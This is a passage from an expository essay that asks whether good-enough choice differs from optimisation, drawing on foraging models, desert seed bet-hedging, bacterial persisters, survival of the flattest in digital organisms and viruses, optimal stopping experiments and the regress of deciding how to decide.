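*Suboptimal foraging theory* (Railsback, 2022) describes foragers that make crude predictions but revise their choices every day. They must survive for ten days and can choose among five patches, which range from a refuge without food to a rich patch where they have only a 60% chance of surviving each day. Every day, each forager picks the patch that looks best, assuming that conditions will not change and that it will stay there until the end. Both assumptions can be wrong, but the foragers' choices and survival came very close to the computed optimum.

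The method still works when foragers compete. In one version, each capture made food 1% harder for later foragers in the same patch to find. Some foragers then used a patch that was more dangerous than another and had originally offered no more food. Each animal's best choice depended on the choices and luck of all the others, and Railsback argues that such cases have no clear optimum. The foragers still picked the option with the highest estimated value, so they were approximate optimisers rather than satisficers in Simon's sense.

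Other recent work has tried to defend the marginal value theorem by changing what the animal is assumed to believe. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* (2024) reports that animals' stays fit the theorem once the model includes Bayesian learning about the surroundings. It also considers animals that misjudge the travel time or how quickly patches run out. Such misjudgements can easily explain long stays. In the earlier example, a forager that thought the 9-minute journey took 16 minutes should stay 8 minutes instead of 6. But if researchers can adjust the assumed beliefs to fit the animal's behaviour, the model is harder to refute than Charnov's original.

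Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, found that people also adjust when they leave a patch according to how the food is distributed and how much time they have. Such flexible behaviour need not involve calculating average rates. Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, list simple rules that animals may use, such as leaving after a fixed number of items, a fixed time or a period without food. They note that these rules can emerge from the interaction between an animal and its surroundings.

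A Bayesian learner and an animal guided by its energy reserves can forage in almost identical ways, so observation alone may not reveal which strategy an animal uses. Higginson and colleagues suggest altering the hormones that regulate feeding, such as ghrelin and leptin, independently of the animal's success in finding food. If an animal began to forage as though food had become scarce when its success had not changed, it would probably be relying on its sense of its own reserves.

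## Desert plants that leave some seeds dormant

The winter annuals of the Sonoran Desert, in Arizona and northern Mexico, sprout after rain and have one season to set seed before they die. A seed cannot reverse germination, and whether the plant succeeds depends largely on rain that falls after it sprouts. In many species, only some of the living seeds germinate each year. The rest stay dormant in the soil, where some of them die.

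Some desert plants leave some of their seeds dormant, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. *Bet hedging in a guild of desert annuals* (Venable, 2007) describes bet-hedging as the evolution of traits that reduce short-term reproductive success in return for lower long-term risk.

### Growth that multiplies

The biologist Dan Cohen worked out how many seeds should germinate in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). Let G be the fraction that germinates, Y the number of new seeds each germinating seed yields, and V the chance that a dormant seed survives the year. From one year to the next, the number of seeds changes by the factor

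G × Y + (1 − G) × V

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, Y is 4 in a good year and 0 in a bad one, and V is 0.9. If every seed germinates, the population quadruples in a good year but dies out in the first bad one. Its average growth factor is still 2.0, the highest possible for any germination fraction. Rees (1994) notes that a plant whose seeds never germinated would also die out, because dormant seeds gradually perish.

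The average is misleading because each year's growth factor multiplies the last. Over ten years, a population whose seeds all germinate each year grows 1,024-fold on average. That average comes entirely from the one chance in 1,024 of ten good years in a row, which would multiply the seeds about a million times, while in every other case no seeds remain.

Long-run growth depends instead on the geometric mean, which for n years is the nth root of the yearly factors multiplied together. If a share p of years are good, its logarithm is

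p × log(GY + (1 − G)V) + (1 − p) × log((1 − G)V)

This is highest where its derivative with respect to G is zero, that is, where

p(Y − V) / (GY + (1 − G)V) = (1 − p) / (1 − G)

Solving for G gives the formula in Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*:

G = (pY − V) / (Y − V)

In the example, the best fraction is (2 − 0.9)/(4 − 0.9), or about 35%. If pY were less than V, the best fraction would be zero.

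| Seeds that germinate | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Average factor | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −10% |
| 20% | 1.52 | 0.72 | 1.12 | +5% |
| 35% | 2.00 | 0.58 | 1.29 | +8% |
| 50% | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.45 | +5% |
| 80% | 3.38 | 0.18 | 1.78 | −22% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | Extinction |

When the yield in good years is very large, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is close to p, the probability of a good year. If 70% of years are good, about 70% of the seeds should germinate. People who matched their guesses to the frequencies of the symbols in the experiment Simon described were making a mistake, because their correct guesses simply added up, whereas a plant loses all its earlier gains if every seed germinates in a bad year.

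### What a seed can go by

A plant with perfect foresight would germinate all its seeds in good years and none in bad ones. In the example, its population would grow by about 90% a year instead of 8%, so most of the shortfall comes from a lack of information about the coming year.

In a 1967 sequel, *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist*, Cohen gave the organism some information about the coming season. If early rain predicted the kind of year correctly 80% of the time, the plant in the example would do best to germinate 74% of its seeds after a promising sign and none after a bad one. Long-run growth would rise to about 31%. The plant would still need to hedge after a promising sign, because one such year in five turns out badly. In *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, Gremer, Kimball and Venable studied how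 hedging and responses to cues work together in 12 species.

A seed's age can also help predict whether conditions are good for germinating. Law and Xue simulated a climate in which good and bad spells each lasted about five years on average. Seeds that germinated during a bad spell left no descendants, so the surviving lines tended to be those whose dormancy had coincided with bad spells. A seed that had been dormant for about as long as a typical bad spell therefore had better prospects if it germinated. The population grew faster when the chance of germinating depended on age, although tracking age beyond the usual length of a bad spell added little. Age is a record of past conditions, much as energy reserves were for Higginson's model animals. If each year's weather is independent of the last, age is useless, and it is best for a constant fraction of seeds to germinate each year.

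### Thirty years of desert records

Cohen's argument implies that species with less reliable reproduction should germinate a smaller fraction of their seeds. Venable tested this on ten species using 21 years of records from Tumamoc, and the Desert Laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks* summarises the result. Reproduction varied from year to year mainly because of rainfall, and some species were much more sensitive to rainfall than others. The more sensitive species germinated a smaller fraction of their seeds, as predicted.

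A harder test is to predict what fraction of seeds will germinate. Jennifer Gremer and Venable built a model for this in 2014, using 30 years of data, and Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, added the effect of rainfall. For each of ten species, they estimated how rainfall affected a plant's chance of reproducing and the number of seeds it produced if it did. They also allowed for crowding, which lowers the yield when many seeds germinate together and so also favors dormancy. In the simple example, if crowding reduced the yield in good years from 4 to 3, the best fraction to germinate would drop from 35% to 29%.

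Cuello and colleagues then looked for the evolutionarily stable germination fraction, one that no rare mutant with a different fraction could displace. These predictions accounted for 69% of the variation in the observed fractions. That is a good fit for a model they did not adjust to match the observations, though ten species is a small sample. The model usually predicted more germination than occurred, so the plants hedged more than predicted. The model may have left out some danger, such as a run of droughts worse than any in the 30 years, or the plants may not be at their optimum.

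Seed survival in the soil mattered most to the fraction of seeds that germinated. A dormant seed's yearly chance of survival ranged from 27% in *Monoptilon bellioides* to 83% in *Evax multicaulis*, and species with higher survival tended to germinate a smaller fraction. Cohen's formula gives the same result, since lowering V from 0.9 to 0.5 in the example raises the best fraction to germinate from 35% to 43%. Species that often reproduced in dry years germinated more of their seeds, while those whose yields rose most steeply with rainfall germinated fewer.

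These comparisons do not show which trait came first. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size fluctuation* (Kim, 2023) models a population partly sheltered from changing conditions, as a seed bank shelters a plant. In the model, genes that made the population fluctuate more could spread when crowding only weakly limited its size. So although risky growth may favour dormancy, a large reserve of dormant seeds may also allow riskier growth to evolve.

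### Different timing from the same genes

Hedging requires seeds with the same genes and surroundings to germinate at different times. *Lobelia inflata*, a North American herb, fertilises itself, so the seeds of one plant are nearly identical genetically. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* (Abley, Goswami and Locke, 2024) describes an experiment in which seeds from the first two fruits of a single plant germinated over 52 days in the same controlled conditions. Such differences probably come from the balance between two hormones, abscisic acid, which blocks germination, and gibberellic acid, which promotes it. Each suppresses the other, so small random differences between seeds might lead one to germinate while another stays dormant.

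Abley and colleagues also tested whether spreading germination over time could save a population. They sowed lines of the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, some of which germinated almost all at once and others over many days. Five or eight days later, they heated the plates to 49°C for half an hour, which killed seedlings but not ungerminated seeds. The variable lines had a larger share of seedlings alive at the end, because some of their seeds had not sprouted before the heating.

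The researchers chose a disaster that kills seedlings but not seeds, so the experiment shows only that hedging can work. Abley and colleagues say that proving hedging is an adaptation in the wild also requires showing that the variability has a genetic basis, matches how unpredictable the local environment is, and improves reproduction under natural conditions. They consider the Sonoran records some of the strongest evidence available.

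Evidence from other organisms is growing. In *Adaptation to Environmental Variability Shapes Dormancy in Daphnia* (2026), the water flea *Daphnia obtusa*, which lives in short-lived ponds, invested more in dormant offspring than *D. pulex*, which lives in more permanent ones. This fits the theory, but the two species could differ for other reasons. *Empirical Evidence of a Bet‐Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode* (2025) argues for bet-hedging in a parasitic worm. For plants, *Seeds as space‐time travelers* (2026) describes the pressures that shape dormancy as still unclear, partly because researchers have rarely studied how hedging and responses to cues evolve together.

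### When the desert gets drier

Hedging protects a population from variable rain much better than from a lasting shortage. If only 30% of years in the example were good, a population that kept germinating 35% of its seeds would shrink by about 16% a year. Germinating about 10%, the new best fraction, would slow the decline to 9% a year but not stop it.

More detailed models of the Sonoran species gave similar results. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) summarizes later work by Cuello and colleagues, in which all ten species became less abundant under projected rainfall. Lower average rainfall harmed them more than less reliable rainfall did. The researchers let each species switch immediately to its ideal germination strategy, which evolution could not do, but this helped only a little. High survival of dormant seeds often gave the most protection.

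### Bacteria that survive antibiotics

A strong dose of an antibiotic kills most of a bacterial population but often leaves a few survivors, called persisters. Their descendants are as vulnerable as the original population, so the persisters have not become genetically resistant. In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues filmed single *E. coli* cells to see how persisters differed from the rest. Normal strains produce too few persisters to find easily, so the team used mutants that produce many more.

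The survivors, called persisters, were already growing slowly or not at all before the drug arrived. In one mutant, they were left over from a period when the culture had stopped growing. Most cells resumed growth about 40 minutes after receiving fresh food, while the persisters took about 14 hours. In another mutant, some cells kept switching into a slow state while the rest of the population grew, and later switched back. Like dormant seeds, slow cells make the population grow less in good times but can restart it after a disaster.

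*Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival* (Umetani, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) weakens the idea that ordinary *E. coli* hedges by randomly sending growing cells into dormancy. The researchers followed more than a million cells of normal strains. In one set of experiments, they exposed about 380,000 cells from growing cultures to ampicillin and found six persisters. All six had been dividing beforehand, about as fast as the cells that died. When the cells came from cultures that had stopped growing, most ampicillin survivors were dormant, but every ciprofloxacin survivor whose history the researchers could trace had been growing.

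*A link between aging and persistence* (2025) likewise found that *E. coli* did not randomly switch into dormancy once it was growing steadily, and ampicillin then killed every cell. When the researchers added the drug only an hour after loading the cells into the device, about 1.2% survived. The survivors were small cells that had probably not started growing again. *Survival of ampicillin-treated uropathogenic Escherichia coli is independent of single-cell growth rates* (2026) also challenges the link between slow growth and survival, in bacteria that infect the urinary tract.

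Dormancy in *E. coli* therefore often seems to begin as a response to lack of food. The population could still be hedging by varying how long its cells take to wake up, since some stay dormant for hours after food returns. Cells that survive the drug while still growing may also differ from their neighbours in ways that matter only once the drug arrives, but their survival can be explained without dormancy.

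### Random switching or sensing

A cell could avoid much of the waste of hedging by detecting a change and responding to it. In 2005 Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler worked out when this benefits a population overall. In their model, a population grows in an environment that changes at random, and each kind of environment suits a different type of cell. Cells with a sensor switch to the right type after each change, but maintaining the sensor constantly slows their growth. Cells that lack a sensor change type at random, so some are always the wrong type, and after a change the few that suit the new environment need time to take over.

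The best rate for cells to switch at random from one type to another is the probability that the next environmental change will favor the new type, divided by the average duration of the present conditions. If conditions last 1,000 hours on average and only one change is possible, one cell in 1,000 should switch each hour. These rates match the statistics of the environment without any cell having measured those statistics.

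In the simplest case, where all conditions last equally long on average, sensing is better only if its cost c, measured as a reduction in growth rate, satisfies

c < [1 + log(Δτ/2) − log(1 + Δ/H) + I] / τ

Here τ is how long conditions last, and Δ is the difference in growth rate between the right type and the wrong ones. H is the rate at which sensing cells respond, and I measures how unpredictable the next conditions are. The logarithms are natural, and the formula applies when conditions last long enough for the population to settle between changes.

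Suppose Δ and H are both 1 per hour and there are only two kinds of conditions, so that I is zero. If conditions last 100 hours, a sensor is worth having if it lowers the growth rate by less than about 0.042 per hour. If they last 1,000 hours, the limit is only about 0.0065, because the sensor slows growth all the time but the cell rarely uses it. Sensing is more valuable when conditions are less predictable. If any of four new conditions could come next with equal probability, the limit at 100 hours would rise to about 0.056. Random switching is therefore most useful when conditions rarely change and sensors slow growth a lot or respond slowly.

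### The seed and its lineage

One objection to calling any of this satisficing is that Cohen's model maximises long-run growth and contains no standard that a seed or plant tries to meet. If anything is optimising, it is the lineage, through natural selection among plants that inherit different germination fractions.

Much of this is right. The theory of the optimum predicted which desert species would germinate fewer seeds, which a theory that required only survival could not have done. In the example, the population can grow if it germinates any fraction between about 12% and 59% of its seeds, so requiring only persistence would rule out very little. A fraction within that range is also not necessarily safe. If two lineages started with equal numbers and had unlimited room, one that germinated 35% of its seeds would typically outnumber one that germinated 50% by about 13 to one after a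 century.

The plant's behaviour is also consistent with expected utility theory. An agent whose utility was the logarithm of the number of seeds it left would germinate 35% of its seeds, because maximising the average logarithm is the same as maximising the geometric mean. The example is therefore evidence only against maximising the average number of seeds. A bird facing a single cold night has a different problem, since it needs enough food by dusk and gains nothing from growth over many years.

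The seed is still not an optimiser, despite this objection. In the example, a seed that germinates leaves two seeds on average by the next year, while one that stays dormant has only a 90% chance of surviving that long. The seed does not compare either number with anything. Its hormones lead it to germinate or wait, and whether that turns out well depends on what its relatives did and the weather that followed. As with *E. coli*'s response to a gradient, natural selection did any optimising, and only for the conditions that past generations met.

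## Viruses and digital organisms: when slower but more robust types win

When mutations (errors in copying genes) are common, a type that copies itself slowly can displace a faster one if most of its mutants still work. In 2001, Claus Wilke, Christoph Adami and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called "survival of the flattest", using computer programs that copy themselves.

### Peaks and plateaus

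The name comes from picturing genomes as places on a map. A genome is the full set of instructions that an organism copies and passes on. Two places are neighbours if a single mutation turns one genome into the other, and the height of each place is how fast its genome copies itself. A high, narrow peak represents a fast genome that almost any mutation would slow down or ruin. A lower plateau represents a slower genome whose neighbours copy themselves about as fast.

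When mutations are rare, most of the population on the peak stays near the top and outgrows the population on the plateau. When mutations are common, most offspring of the peak population land on the slopes. Offspring of the plateau population mutate just as often but lose little fitness.

A simplified formula shows when the lead changes. Let r be the number of copies a type makes in each round, U the average number of mutations per copy, and h the share of mutations that do harm. If a harmful mutation stops a copy from reproducing and other mutations have no effect, then

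effective growth = r × exp(−U × h)

The table compares a fast type, which makes 10 copies and is harmed by 90% of mutations, with a slow type, which makes 5 copies and is harmed by 30%.

| Mutations per copy | Working copies, fast type | Working copies, slow type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| 1.16 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

At two mutations per copy, about 17% of the fast type's copies work, compared with 55% of the slow type's. If the two types started equally common, the slow one would outnumber the fast one by about 160 to one after ten rounds.

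For more than 30 years, population geneticists relied on a 1966 formula in which a population's average growth depends only on its fastest type and its mutation rate. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, point out that this formula assumes the fastest type has no harmless mutations. If every mutation in the example were harmful, both types would lose the same share of their copies, and the fast one would keep its two-to-one lead at any mutation rate. In 1988, Peter Schuster and Jörg Swetina showed that a flatter peak could win at high mutation rates, but only when it was nearly as high as its rival.

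Real mutations do varying amounts of harm. An appendix to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats each peak as a bell-shaped hill and each mutation as a random step, and finds that a lower, wider hill can still win. For example, one hill might have height 10 and width 1, and another height 5 and width 5, with genomes that vary along a single line. If a typical step is 0.1 long, average growth settles at about 9.5 on the first hill and 5.0 on the second. If a typical step is 3 long, the second hill wins, with average growth of 3.7 against 3.0.

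A slower type also has to establish itself, often starting as a single mutant among faster rivals. According to Wilke and Adami, such a mutant can take over only if the strain it founds would outgrow the existing one. Its chance of taking over depends mainly on how well its mutated descendants work, and its own copying speed has little effect.

### Forty pairs of self-copying programs

The digital organisms in the 2001 experiment were lists of computer instructions that copied themselves within a reserved area of memory. They competed for processor time, and a copying error could change an instruction or repeat a sequence of them. According to Caltech, where Wilke and Adami worked, the programs did not evolve towards a target chosen in advance.

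The researchers started with 40 different ancestors. They grew two populations from each under the same conditions, except that one population mutated four times as often as the other. After 1,000 generations, the programs that had evolved with fewer mutations tended to copy themselves faster. The researchers selected the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed. Without mutations, the fast program was at least 50% faster than the slow one in all 12 pairs, and more than ten times as fast in two of them.

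The members of each pair then competed at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the fast program won at low rates, but at high rates the slow one drove it to extinction. In one pair, the slow program began to win at a mutation rate of about 1.25. The researchers could predict this point by measuring how each strain's average growth fell as mutations became more frequent. A program's own speed was not enough to predict the winner, because the outcome also depended on its mutants.

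This is strong evidence that the effect does not require the two types to be almost equally fast. It is less clear what made the slow programs robust. Wilke and Adami report that programs of a fixed length still became more robust at high mutation rates, but typically slower. Their instructions seem to have evolved to tolerate errors better, possibly by adding redundancy and losing highly optimised functions.

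*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a similar trend in another kind of digital organism. At a high mutation rate, lethal mutations became rarer over time, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. Robustness therefore increased, but this measurement does not show a slower type displacing a faster one.

### Tests in viroids and viruses

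RNA viruses are good candidates for the effect because they can average about one mutation per genome per generation. In an early experiment with vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, Juan Carlos de la Torre and John Holland found that one strain took over when it started as a tenth of the population, but not as a thousandth. Wilke and Adami did not consider this clear evidence of the effect, because the smaller group could have failed by chance or the strain could have had an advantage only when it was common.

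In 2006, Codoñer and colleagues tested the idea with viroids, small pieces of RNA that infect plants and code for no proteins. They compared a slow, highly variable viroid with a faster, less variable one. When they exposed the plants to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations, the slow viroid improved relative to the fast one. This fits the theory, but high variability is only indirect evidence of robustness, since a viroid could also be variable because it mutates often.

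In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) tested robustness more directly in two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. They started each population from a single virus, let it evolve in hamster cells for about 100 generations, and then estimated the growth of 1,000 viruses from each. Population A contained the fastest-growing viruses but also many that grew poorly, while viruses in population B mostly grew at intermediate rates.

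B's viruses could have been more alike because they mutated less or because their mutations did less harm. The researchers sequenced two regions of the genome and found mutations about twice as often in B as in A, which suggested that B was more robust to mutation.

Another experiment supported this explanation. The researchers kept 24 lines from each population going for about 25 generations, starting each new culture from a randomly chosen patch of infected cells, which gave natural selection little chance to remove harmful mutations. A's lines lost more fitness than B's. The researchers estimated that an average harmful mutation reduced fitness by about 44% in A and 6% in B, and found no significant difference in how often harmful mutations occurred. B therefore had an advantage because its harmful mutations were milder, whereas the slow type in the simplified formula has fewer of them.

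When the two populations competed under normal conditions, A won. The researchers then added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations. B did better as the dose increased, and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. B also gained on A with higher doses of a second mutagen. Simulations that used only the growth of individual viruses had predicted that A would win.

B might instead have been better at keeping the mutagen out of its genome. A high dose of 5-fluorouracil made mutations about five times as frequent in A but only about three times as frequent in B. But B still had more mutations than A, so Sanjuán and colleagues concluded that any such resistance could not explain the result.

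This is good evidence that robustness can determine which virus wins, but it comes from one pair of populations, and the robust one won only at an artificially high mutation rate. Population B was already robust before the researchers added the mutagen, so the experiment did not show robustness evolving in response to it.

### How much robustness helps a virus

A high mutation rate does not by itself make a virus robust. Sanjuán and colleagues note that RNA viruses are generally more sensitive to mutations than more complex microorganisms. RNA viruses have compact genomes with little redundancy and no repair systems. Their populations are also usually very large, which helps natural selection remove harmful mutations and preserve the original genome.

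The effect could matter in medicine because some researchers hope to treat infections by lethal mutagenesis, raising a virus's mutation rate until the virus dies out. A virus might resist this treatment by becoming more robust. Graci, Gnädig and colleagues found in *Mutational robustness of an RNA virus influences sensitivity to lethal mutagenesis* that coxsackievirus B3 was less robust than poliovirus and more sensitive to mutagens. *In-Host Flat-like Quasispecies* applies the idea to infections in patients, where a large, varied population of working mutants could include some that escape treatment.

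Robustness may still give viruses only limited protection against extinction. In *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?*, O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010) used models to show that a higher mutation rate can favour more robust viruses, but that the evolution of robustness is unlikely to greatly increase the mutation rate needed to make extinction certain.

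In the numerical example, robustness seems to give more protection. If each parent must leave at least one working copy to replace itself, the fast type will die out above about 2.6 mutations per copy and the slow type above about 5.4. But these types already differ greatly in robustness, and a virus under treatment would have to evolve that difference before it died out.

Robustness can also affect how well a population adapts. *Costs and benefits of mutational robustness in RNA viruses* combines theory, simulations and experiments, and finds that robustness lets a population carry more harmless genetic variety. This variety can help the population adapt to a new environment, but under some conditions robustness hinders adaptation. One reason may be that a genome that hides the effects of harmful mutations can also hide the effects of useful ones.

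*Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes a model in which mutants interact with one another. In most cases, robustness did not increase. When flatter types did evolve, they usually lost to types that produced a highly structured set of different mutants. A flat type is therefore less likely to win when a mutant's success depends on more than how fast it copies itself.

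### What the slower type maximises

Digital organisms are not naturally occurring computational systems in Sulis's sense. People created them, and the researchers kept their surroundings the same apart from the mutation rate. The International Society for Artificial Life's *Introduction to digital evolution* explains that such programs really evolve, because they inherit instructions, vary and undergo selection, but that their evolution may differ greatly from evolution in nature. The experiments with vesicular stomatitis virus are therefore an important check, although a virus is a borderline case of a natural system.

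A more basic objection is that the slower type still wins by scoring highest on some measure. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, argue that the flattest type wins because it is the fittest. They define effective fitness as copying ability multiplied by robustness to mutation, the product that the simplified formula calculates. Natural selection favours the type with the highest effective fitness whether mutations are rare or common. Wilke similarly told Caltech in 2001 that the organisms with the best combination of speed and robustness would win.

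Tejero and colleagues apply this argument to the "error catastrophe", in which a population loses its fastest-copying sequence once the mutation rate passes a threshold. In their simplest model, one sequence makes 10 copies in the time that any of its mutants makes two. Mutants never change back, so all their copies are mutants too. The original sequence persists only if more than a fifth of its copies are perfect, because it must make more than two perfect copies in that time to outgrow the mutants. Tejero and colleagues describe its loss as natural selection favouring the mutants, which copy slowly but lose nothing from further errors, whereas some researchers had described it as mutation overwhelming natural selection.

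A population's robustness can also change as the mutation rate rises. In another of their models, population A's original type copies faster than B's but is more sensitive to errors. A wins when the error rate is below about 2.8% per position in the sequence, B wins between there and about 4.1%, and A wins again above that. At those rates, A consists of mutants that copy more slowly than its original type but are unaffected by further errors.

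These findings support only a limited version of the claim that resilience comes before optimality. They concern robustness rather than resilience, because the winning types keep working despite mutations and do not have to recover from them. They show that maximising copying speed alone can be a losing strategy, but not that a type only has to be good enough to survive. At half a mutation per copy, the slow type in the example leaves 4.3 working copies per round, which is more than enough to sustain it alone, but it still loses to the fast type if they compete for limited space.

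Between about 1.2 and 2.6 mutations per copy, either type could survive alone, but the slow, more robust type wins because it leaves more working copies. Above 2.6, the fast type would die out even without a rival, so survival requires robustness only above that rate.

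## Whether good-enough choice is optimisation with costs included

A defender of the classical theory can accept most of what the biological cases show and still deny that settling for good enough is an alternative to optimising. The argument has three steps:

1. Searching and thinking use up time, energy and attention.
2. Once an agent counts these costs, its best plan is usually to stop before it has examined every option.
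3. An agent that stops at something good enough is therefore following the best plan, so it is an optimiser.

Few people would dispute that search has costs or that these costs are a reason to stop early. The claim that good-enough choice is therefore optimisation with costs included is harder to defend, because an agent can stop early and still stop at the wrong time. Still, the mathematics of stopping makes the claim look plausible.

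### When to stop looking

Suppose offers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Each look costs 0.02, and the searcher can go back to an earlier offer. If the best offer so far is worth x, the next one will beat it with probability 1 − x. When it does, the average improvement is (1 − x)/2. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

(1 − x) × (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)²/2

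The searcher should keep looking while this is more than 0.02 and stop when the best offer reaches the level k at which the two are equal:

(1 − k)²/2 = 0.02, so k = 1 − √0.04 = 0.8

An agent needs to think only one look ahead. Its best offer so far can't get worse, so if another look isn't worth its cost now, it never will be.

This searcher behaves much like Simon's house seller. It takes the first offer worth at least 0.8, whether that offer is worth 0.81 or 0.99. Its standard also falls as search becomes harder, so that if each look costs 0.08, the best standard is 0.6. The table shows how other standards would do when each look costs 0.02.

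| Standard | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

Any standard between 0.6 and 0.9 gives a result within about 6% of the best. Because the results differ so little, it is hard to distinguish a searcher that guessed its standard from one that calculated it, as with the bird leaving a berry patch.

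Changing the conditions could show whether a searcher is optimising or satisficing. The optimal level depends only on the cost of a look and the distribution of offers, not on how many offers remain or how long the search has lasted. Simon's aspiration level, however, falls after a run of bad offers. A defender of the optimisation view can reply that a searcher who does not know the distribution should also lower its standard after bad offers, because they are evidence that good ones are rare. In a fair test, the searchers therefore have to be told the distribution.

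### An experiment with hidden sums

Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), ran such a test with students at New York University. Each option was a sum of money written as a string of additions and subtractions, so it took effort to work out its value. A set had 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven operations in each option. The students saw a graph of the distribution of values, which averaged about $4.

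In the basic task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the highest amount available. When there were 40 options, each with seven operations, they missed the best one 65% of the time.

The researchers gave another 76 students a task with a different incentive to follow the search as it happened. These students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round, and their payment depended on which option was selected at a random moment. This gave them a reason to switch whenever they found a better option. Most switches went from a lower value to a higher one, which suggests that the students worked out the value of the options one by one.

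The students tended to keep searching while their current option was below a threshold value and to stop once they had one above it. A single threshold for each type of set accounted for about 86% of decisions with the simpler sums and 78% with the harder ones, compared with 50% for random stopping. Students who found a high value at the start stopped quickly, which suggests they were not simply searching for a fixed time.

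All this fits both Simon's model and optimal stopping. Caplin and colleagues then looked at how the levels changed. These are their estimates for the task without a time limit:

| Options in the set | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.05 | $8.41 |
| 20 | $11.73 | $8.39 |
| 40 | $16.38 | $10.39 |

The students set lower standards for harder sums, as the optimal rule recommends when each look costs more. But they also set higher standards when there were more options, which should make no difference under that rule. If the students valued money in proportion to its amount, their standard of $10.05 for the shorter list would be optimal if each look cost about 32 cents, and their standard of $16.38 for the longer list would be optimal if each look cost about 6 cents. Anyone who claims that the students were optimising with costs included would have to explain why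 the same kind of sum took about a fifth of the effort in a longer list.

The way the researchers counted stops may explain some of the rise. A choosy student with only 10 options would often examine them all and end up with the best, and the researchers did not count such rounds as decisions to stop. The stops they counted in small sets may therefore have come mostly from less choosy students.

The two-minute task provided another test. As time passed, the moment that determined payment was more likely to have already gone by, so further search was worth less and the best standard fell. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students lowered their standards during a round. They suggest that the students may have satisficed for Simon's original reason, using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings. The students showed some signs of adjustment, since their standards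 were lower in this task than in the untimed one in four of six comparisons.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. So people's standards seem to respond to costs, but not exactly as an optimiser's would.

### Deciding how to decide

The searcher had to know the cost of a look and the distribution of offers, then solve an equation, to find the level of 0.8. That work also has a cost. A searcher that guessed 0.7 would average 0.783, so calculating the best level would gain it only 0.017, less than the cost of one look. If the calculation costs more than 0.017, the searcher should skip it. But the searcher cannot know how small the gain is without doing the calculation or estimating its result, and estimating has a cost too.

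In 1967, Savage asked whether expected utility theory could allow for the cost of computing a digit of π when that cost is more than the prize for getting it right, or whether this would lead to paradox. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) starts from this passage.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In the simplest version of the problem, the person chooses an amount. A fuller version includes choosing a method for working out the amount, and a still fuller one includes choosing how to pick the method, with no obvious place to stop. A theory that lets the agent optimise at one of these levels without effort has to explain why thinking takes effort at the levels below.

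Lipman argues that the regress is harmless. In his example, an agent can take $100 or choose a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent knows this rule but doesn't know whether the number is prime. It could also try to compute the answer, look for an approximation or buy a book of algorithms. It may be unsure how well any of these would work, and each new uncertainty brings new ways to resolve it.

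Lipman requires the modeller, rather than the agent, to list all these options. He proved that the list eventually stops growing if the modeller keeps extending it, beyond every finite level if necessary. The list then contains every way the agent has of thinking further, and the agent takes the option that looks best to it.

The proof shows that one can consistently describe a limited agent as an optimiser if "best" means best as the agent sees it. Lipman allows that the agent's view may be "totally inaccurate". Almost any satisficer is an optimiser in this sense, and the description predicts nothing until someone specifies how the agent sees its situation.

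Thorstad doubts that such long chains of problems are very relevant to those limited agents face, because each level takes more work to solve and the benefits soon diminish. He also reports a discouraging result from *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, in which Mongin found a solution only for an agent whose deliberation leads to the same action in every state of the world, and which would therefore ignore all evidence.

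The regress is a problem only for agents that choose how to choose. *E. coli* inherits a rule for when to tumble, so it never deliberates about it. The defender can therefore look for the optimum in the agent's design instead of its deliberations.

### The best program for the machine

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), took this route. They describe a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Making the program choose the best amount of thinking for each move would not solve the problem, because that choice also takes time and may be harder than choosing the move. They proposed judging whole programs instead. An agent is *bounded optimal* if its program does at least as well in its surroundings as any other program that its hardware could run:

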